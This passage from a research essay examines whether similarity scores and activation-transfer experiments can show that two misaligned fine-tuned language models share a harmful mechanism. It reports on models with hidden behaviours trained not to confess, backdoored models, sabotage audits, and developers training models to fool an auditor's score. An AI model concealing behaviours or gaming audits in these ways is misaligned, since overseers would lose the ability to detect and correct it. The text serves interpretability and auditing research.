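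These edits all translated the subspace from activations into weights in the same way. Nadaf did not try editing the separate weight subspace where the harmful fine-tunes concentrate their changes, and judged the edits by log-probabilities, not written answers. The failures therefore rule out one kind of weight edit. They also show that finding a common subspace in two models' activations is not enough to give an auditor a weight edit that repairs both.

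### Transfer between different base models

Fine-tunes of different base models have no units in common, so a researcher has to translate a direction from one model before using it in another. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried this with small models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral), all fine-tuned on the same insecure code. Each model's direction was the average activation shift between the base model and the fine-tune on 115 prompts. Syed fitted a linear map between two models' activations on the same prompts, used it to translate one model's direction into the other's activation space, and subtracted the translated direction there.

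Syed measured code spillover, not harmful advice. Code spillover means answers that contain code or refer to insecure programming when the prompt does not call for it. The table gives the reduction in such answers, out of 115. The diagonal entries are for each model's own direction.

| Direction from | In Qwen | In Gemma | In Llama | In Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 | 0 | 46 | 25 |
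| Gemma | 43 | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Ministral | 1 | 0 | 13 | 38 |

Six of the 12 transfers between families reduced spillover by 13 or more answers. Gemma's direction worked in all three other models, but none of theirs worked in Gemma. Every other model's direction worked in Llama, but Llama's worked in none of them. If the four models shared one mechanism and the maps translated it well, transfer between any two models should succeed about equally both ways.

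The six successful transfers are weak evidence of a shared cause because all of them failed the controls. Syed repeated each transfer with a random direction of the same length, a direction perpendicular to the translated one, and a direction from the wrong layer or model. A transfer passed if every control had less than half its effect, but in all six the random direction had at least half. The models' own directions passed in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while Gemma's gave mixed results that depended on the random seed. The direction translated from Gemma reduced spillover in Qwen more than Qwen's own direction did, which would be odd if it worked by targeting the same cause.

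One possible reason is that each control is as long as the vector it is compared with, and a translated vector may be so long that subtracting almost any vector of that length stops the model from writing code. Geometric agreement also did not predict how many answers with code a direction would remove. Ministral's direction, translated into Qwen, separated Qwen's fine-tune from its base model with 85% accuracy but removed one such answer, whereas Qwen's direction, translated into Llama, had 77% accuracy and removed 46.

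### Similar is not interchangeable

A test of factual recall gave much clearer evidence of transfer, because the researchers could predict exactly what a successful transfer would do. In *Plato's Key* (2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues moved facts between 12 pretrained models from eight families. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a model normally continues with "Berlin". They replaced that model's activation at "Germany" with a translated version of another model's activation at "France". The transfer succeeded if the answer became "Paris".

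The translation is a rotation and a single change of scale. For a donor activation $z_A$ it gives

$$\hat z_B=\mu_B+s\,R\,(z_A-\mu_A)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average activations, $R$ is the rotation that the Procrustes method finds and $s$ matches the overall spread. Cheng and colleagues fitted it on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew and tested it on others. Over 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%. Random rotations and other controls never exceeded 2.2%.

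This strongly supports the idea that separately trained models arrange facts in similar ways. But two representations can be similar under CKA and the Procrustes distance, which ignore rotation and scale, without being interchangeable. Donor activations worked less often than the recipient's own. When Cheng and colleagues inserted the recipient's own activation for "France", the median success rate was 55%. The gap was larger for some pairs. Activations from Qwen2.5-14B worked 38% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose own worked 63% of the time. More flexible maps rarely closed the gap.

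The comparison also shows why an auditor needs a ceiling as well as a random control. Swapping one activation often fails even when nothing needs translating, so the ceiling here is 55% rather than 100%, and a success rate of 41% looks fairly good against it.

A transfer that produces a specific behaviour in the target model is much stronger evidence of a shared cause than one that only suppresses a behaviour. Many random changes to a model will make it write less code, but hardly any will make it name the capital of France when asked about Germany.

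Cárdenas Piepereit found an even larger gap between how similar activations are and whether another model can use them. A trained network translated activations between three pairs of language models well enough to identify the matching question among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Injecting the translated activations while the target model wrote an answer had a detectable effect for only one pair. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the text matched the injected question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. Both transfers into Mistral-7B failed, although one had the best translation accuracy. Even in the successful pair, Phi-3-mini rarely gave the right answer. When injected with an activation for "What is the square of 9?", for example, it wrote about the area of a triangle.

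### Why a successful transfer does not prove identity

The medical and financial models may be misaligned for different reasons even if adding the medical model's direction makes the financial model more misaligned and adding random directions does not. Nadaf's subspace made the original Qwen model, which was not itself misaligned, give misaligned answers almost half of the time. If the base model already responds to a generic harmful direction, every fine-tune of it probably will too, including harmless ones. The informative comparison is therefore with the base model and a harmless fine-tune. The experiment is evidence about the financial model's own misalignment only if that model responds more strongly than both.

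Ablation avoids part of this problem, since removing a direction that a model does not use should have little effect. But most successful ablations are partial. If removing one subspace cut misalignment by 36% in both models, the remaining 64% could still have entirely different causes in each, so the size of the remainder matters more than whether the same ablation worked in both.

Training can also produce the same behaviour in a different way. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-7B away from its misalignment direction throughout fine-tuning on bad medical advice. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%, with a similar but smaller effect at 32 billion parameters. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate at either size. According to Nadaf, their explanation is that training compensates for the activations being pushed the other way. A model trained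 this way could misbehave on the same prompts as an ordinary fine-tune but depend on quite different internal changes.

Swapping a component between two models can succeed on every test prompt even if the component responds to different prompts outside the test set. For example, two heads may write the same vector on nine test prompts because both respond to requests for advice, while on other prompts one responds to mentions of money and the other to mentions of illness. The swap would succeed on all nine without revealing this difference. Swapping the heads on prompts that only one of the models answers harmfully would be more informative. If the target model takes on the donor's pattern of harmful answers, the difference between the heads affects which prompts get harmful answers. If the target's pattern stays the same, the difference between the models lies elsewhere.

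## What an audit would need before relying on a score

An auditor with dozens of fine-tunes to compare cannot run patching experiments on every pair, so a similarity score that takes minutes to compute would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong, depending on how often. An auditor can treat the score like a medical test, where a result above some threshold counts as positive for a shared harmful mechanism. The hit rate is then the share of pairs with a common mechanism that the test flags, and the false-match rate is the share it flags among pairs without one. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for CKA, RSA or the cosine between misalignment directions.

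### Comparison groups

An audit needs several kinds of model pairs to measure the rates, because a score can be high or low for several reasons unrelated to mechanism.

| Pair of fine-tunes | Wrong conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|
| Same harmful data, different seeds | The models went wrong in different ways, when the score merely varies between training runs |
| One harmful and one harmless, same domain and format | The models share a harmful mechanism, when they share a topic, a style or the effects of any fine-tuning |
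| Both harmful, but an intervention that works on one fails on the other | All misaligned fine-tunes of a base model share a mechanism |
| Both harmful, different base models | A high score reflects a common mechanism, when it reflects a common base model |

Pairs of models trained on the same data show how high the score can realistically go. Haseeb and Tahir found that any two of their three harmful fine-tunes shared seven of their ten highest-ranked attention heads, but they did not train a second medical model with another seed. If two medical models also shared about seven, the overlap between domains would be as high as could be expected. But identical data does not guarantee an identical mechanism. Ding and colleagues' BERT fine-tunes behaved very differently on misleading sentence pairs even though they had the same training data.

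The harmless fine-tune has to match the harmful one closely, including in topic and response length. Minder and colleagues could read a fine-tune's training domain from its activations, so a harmless model trained on cookery would differ from a harmful medical model in topic as well as harmfulness. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained the effect.

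Syed included a control of this kind, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on secure code with the same settings as on insecure code. The direction from the insecure-code model separated its activations from the base model's with 99.6% accuracy. The direction from the secure-code model had an accuracy of 50.0%, no better than guessing, and an effect size of zero. Syed concludes that the geometry depends on the content of the training data. But Syed's directions are average activation shifts, so an effect size of zero implies that training on secure code hardly moved the activations. A harmless control is most informative when it has changed the model about as much as the harmful data did.

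The medical and insecure-code fine-tunes of Olmo are the best-documented example of failed transfer. Li and colleagues made the medical model worse by using the insecure-code model's direction on it. Such pairs are the hardest test for a score because both models are misaligned and share a base model. Their labels are also the least certain, because an intervention can fail to transfer even when two models share a mechanism.

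Comparing fine-tunes of different base models avoids the shared inherited components that push scores up. But a low score is then hard to interpret, because a difference in architecture alone may lower it. The auditor therefore needs a harmless fine-tune of each base model, to see whether two harmful models are more alike than a harmful and a harmless one. Syed, whose translated directions did no better than random ones, recommends that auditors look for misalignment within each model separately.

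### Whether labelled pairs exist

An auditor needs pairs of misaligned models known to share a mechanism to calculate a hit rate, and pairs known not to share one to calculate a false-match rate. No such collection seems to exist. The closest thing for language models is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. Four models have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and each then went through one of two kinds of training not to confess.

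The benchmark has 84 pairs of models with the same behaviour and 1,456 with different behaviours. But these labels describe behaviour, and two models could flatter users for different reasons. In 28 pairs, the models differ only in their training against confession. That training added new weights and froze the ones that had instilled the behaviour, so the two models probably share the weights responsible, which is close to having a known common mechanism. However, these pairs would be easy to recognise as similar, and the benchmark has no pairs with the same behaviour and mechanisms known to differ.

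Researchers can build both kinds of pair with very small models, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes. They first learn several explicit programs that solve one task and read them to check that they differ. They then train transformers with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048 to follow a chosen program. Error rates measured on these models would be a useful start, but they might not hold for a fine-tuned model with billions of parameters, whose misalignment may not follow any program that a person could write down.

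A labelled set would also need prompts that bring out the harmful behaviour. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Existing similarity metrics that used only weights or only inputs without the trigger missed it. The paper proposes a metric that compares mechanisms through weights, but it works only for networks with unusual activation functions. According to the paper, a metric that meets all its criteria and is practical to compute does not appear possible for ordinary networks.

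### An invented example

Suppose a labelled set did exist. The numbers here are invented. An auditor picks a threshold and tests it on 20 pairs known to share a mechanism and 20 known not to. It flags 18 of the first 20 and 6 of the second, so the hit rate is 90% and the false-match rate is 30%. The likelihood ratio tells the auditor how much a flag should change their mind:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{18/20}{6/20}=3,\qquad \text{odds after}=\text{LR}\times\text{odds before}$$

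If the auditor gave a new pair a 20% chance of sharing a mechanism before seeing the score, the odds were 0.25. A flag raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of (2/20)/(14/20), or 1/7, which lowers the odds.

| Probability before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 13% |

Even if a test catches 90% of true matches, most of the pairs it flags would not share a mechanism when the prior is 20%. This test is better at ruling out a shared mechanism than at establishing one.

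The result is also imprecise. With only 20 pairs of each kind, a 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 1.5 to 6, so a prior of 20% could rise to anything between 27% and 60%. That interval assumes the pairs are independent, and it is probably too narrow if they share models. Seven models are enough to make 21 pairs, and one unusual model would affect six of them.

The choice of pairs without a common mechanism also matters, because easy comparisons can make a score look more informative than it is for the pairs an auditor needs to judge. Suppose that ten of the 20 pairs are fine-tunes of different base models and the test flags none of them, while the other ten are fine-tunes of one base model and the test flags six. For an auditor comparing two fine-tunes of one base model, the false-match rate is then 60% and the likelihood ratio is 1.5, half the ratio calculated with all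 20 pairs. A flag would raise a prior of 20% to only 27%.

To raise the probability that two models share a mechanism from 50% to 95%, an auditor would need a match result with a likelihood ratio of 19. If the test has a hit rate of 90%, its false-match rate must be below 5%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 60 independent pairs known not to share a mechanism, and the test must flag none of them.

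### Searching for a high score

The calculation assumes that the auditor fixed the layer, the score and the prompts before looking at the results. In practice it is tempting to try several and report the best. Two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B have 36 pairs of corresponding layers, so four scores on three sets of prompts make 432 comparisons. With a false-match rate of $\alpha$ for each of $m$ independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

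$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

With a false-match rate of 5% per comparison, the chance of at least one false match in 20 independent comparisons is 64%. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the true figure would be lower, but it still rises with every comparison. In the invented example, an auditor who tries three independent scores and counts a flag from any of them has a hit rate of 99.9% but a false-match rate of 66%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

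*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives how much searching can inflate a score. When a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the highest score $T_{\max}$, its expected value for unrelated representations satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of layer pairs, $\mu$ is the average score by chance, $\sigma$ measures how much scores vary by chance and $C$ is a constant. In a simulation with pure noise, the highest CKA score was systematically greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

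The simplest remedy is to fix the layer, score, prompts and threshold using one set of models before measuring the error rates on another. The prompts need as much care as the other choices, because in the vowel study the choice of categories mattered more than the difference between the models.

If the auditor does want to search, a permutation test can correct for it. The auditor shuffles the order of one model's inputs, applying the same shuffle to all its layers, and repeats the entire search. After $K$ shuffles, the p-value is

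$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles whose best score is at least the observed best}\}}{K+1}$$

Repeating the whole search is essential. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, some of the inflation remained. Correcting the whole search changed a well-known result, the apparent tendency of language models and image models to become more alike as the language models improve. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same kind of correction.

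An auditor should also choose the correction method in advance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting a maximum over layers can reverse which of two model pairs scores higher, because the threshold tends to follow whichever layers have the highest chance score. The weaker trend in CKA could therefore come partly from the correction itself.

For two fine-tunes of one base model, however, shuffling inputs does not correct for the similarity they inherited. A more relevant test is to shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless". For example, an auditor might choose eight topics, prepare a harmful dataset and a matched harmless one for each, and fine-tune one model on each of the 16 datasets. The auditor then measures how much more alike the eight harmful models are than the eight harmless ones, and may search over layers and scores to do so. If harm makes no difference, swapping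 the two labels within any topic should not matter. There are $2^8=256$ ways to assign the labels, and the auditor repeats the search for each. If the true labels give the largest difference, the p-value is 1/256, or 0.4%. With only four topics, it could not go below 1/16, which is over 6%.

A low p-value here would show that harmful training gives the models something in common beyond what harmless training gives them, but not that this shared part causes the harm.

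### Identifying which base model a fine-tune came from

CKA is already used to test whether one model was derived from another, a task for which the right answers are known. Developers sometimes present a fine-tune of somebody else's model as their own, and the owner of the original may want to prove where it came from. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the suspect model with the original using linear CKA on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

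In the first results, the average CKA with Llama-2-7B at layer 18 was 0.9973 for models derived from it and 0.2223 for unrelated models. CKA also kept working after fine-tuning that made weight-based methods fail.

| Fine-tune of Llama-2-7B | Training data | CKA with Llama-2-7B | Cosine between the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million tokens | 0.9950 | 0.9979 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion tokens | 0.9979 | 0.0250 |
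| Code Llama | 500 billion tokens | 0.9947 | 0.0105 |
| Llemma (mathematics) | 700 billion tokens | 0.9962 | 0.0098 |

Later evaluations are less favourable. Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure on 14 models from seven families. Standard CKA between unrelated models averaged 0.718 and was always above 0.5, the level below which REEF treats models as unrelated. That threshold worked well for Llama-2, but here it would have falsely matched every unrelated pair.

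*SoK* (2025), a survey of such methods, tested REEF on 149 models of known origin. A randomly chosen derived model scored higher than an unrelated one about 90% of the time. At a threshold that falsely matched 1% of unrelated models, REEF recognised 63.4% of derived models, while two methods that compare weights recognised 94.3% and 99.2%. White-box methods designed for language models do much worse on models that handle both images and text, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

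Close relatives are the hardest models to tell apart. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) tested REEF on 22 fine-tuned models, using a list of 19 candidate parents that included siblings and other relatives. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. Their own method, which tracks how a model's answer probabilities shift when the question changes slightly, identified the true parent in all 22. Because the same models appear in many pairs, they resampled whole models to estimate the uncertainty.

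Even so, a hit rate of 63.4% at a false-match rate of 1% gives a likelihood ratio of about 63, so a match is strong evidence of a model's origin. An auditor might hope that the score would be as good for identifying the model's mechanism.

The table above shows why it would not be. CKA identifies a model's origin well because it is barely sensitive to what fine-tuning changes. A model's CKA with Llama-2 is 0.9950 after fine-tuning on 5 million tokens of financial text and 0.9962 after 700 billion tokens of mathematics. These two values also set a minimum for the CKA between the fine-tuned models. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and such angles obey the triangle inequality. The finance and mathematics models are 5.7 and 5.0 degrees from Llama-2, so they are at most 10.7 degrees apart and their CKA is at least 0.98.

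If a finance model and a mathematics model must score 0.98 because they share an origin, a similar score between two misaligned fine-tunes is very little evidence that they learned the same misalignment. All the models in such an audit would have the same origin, so CKA's ability to detect a shared origin would not help distinguish the pairs. A score for mechanism has to ignore what the models inherited and respond to what changed, which is nearly the opposite of what detecting a shared origin requires.

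### What current audits claim

Auditors use evidence from a model's internals (white-box evidence), but mostly to find out what is wrong with a single model. In *AuditBench*, an AI agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which needs no access to internals, raised that to 58.0% by having another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue.

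White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. Steering models toward honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal accurate evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes made little use of the tool or could not tell the evidence from noise. These results concern finding behaviours, so they do not show how well white-box tools would compare mechanisms, but they do suggest testing a similarity score within a complete audit as well as on its own.

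The audit work listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also focuses on individual models. In March 2025 the company trained a model with a hidden objective to test auditors, and in January 2026 it tested whether its pre-deployment audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview examines internal representations that may drive misbehaviour, but only within a single model.

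Other work does compare two models, usually the same model before and after a change. Anthropic likens this to the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, so they don't have to review the whole program. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI describe selecting the learned features whose activity changes most after problematic fine-tuning, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

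None of these audits, system cards or benchmarks seems to claim that two misaligned models share a mechanism. The closest claim comes from a research paper. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a "toxic persona" feature most strongly controls emergent misalignment and can predict whether a model will show it. The claim covers models fine-tuned on different kinds of data, but it is based on how the feature affects behaviour, not on a similarity score between models.

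*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* discusses a white-box method that describes activations in words but sometimes makes up details. It describes the method as ready for pre-deployment audits as a source of hypotheses, provided that auditors check them independently. A similarity score is also uncertain evidence and could be used the same way, to choose which pairs of models to test first with patching or ablation.

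### When the developer knows about the score

Any error rate applies only to models like those in the labelled set. A developer who knows which score an auditor will use can train a model to produce a favourable value, much as Davari and colleagues trained image networks to produce CKA maps of their choice. The score would then partly reflect that training, and a likelihood ratio estimated from ordinary fine-tunes would overstate the strength of the evidence.

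There is some evidence that similarity scores are difficult to manipulate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to hide a fine-tuned model's origin by training it to have a low CKA with the original, and this seriously damaged its general abilities. But hiding a model's origin means changing the large components on which most of its abilities may depend. A score for comparing mechanisms would have to focus on the much smaller changes from fine-tuning, which a developer could probably alter with less damage.

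*AuditBench* suggests how much such training could matter. Its models learned only to avoid confessing, not to defeat any particular tool, but tools that helped the agent with the easier models often made it less successful on models trained more strongly against confessing.

An auditor can make the score harder for the developer to target by choosing the prompts and layers after receiving the model, and by not announcing which scores will count. A score the developer computed on prompts it chose deserves much less weight.
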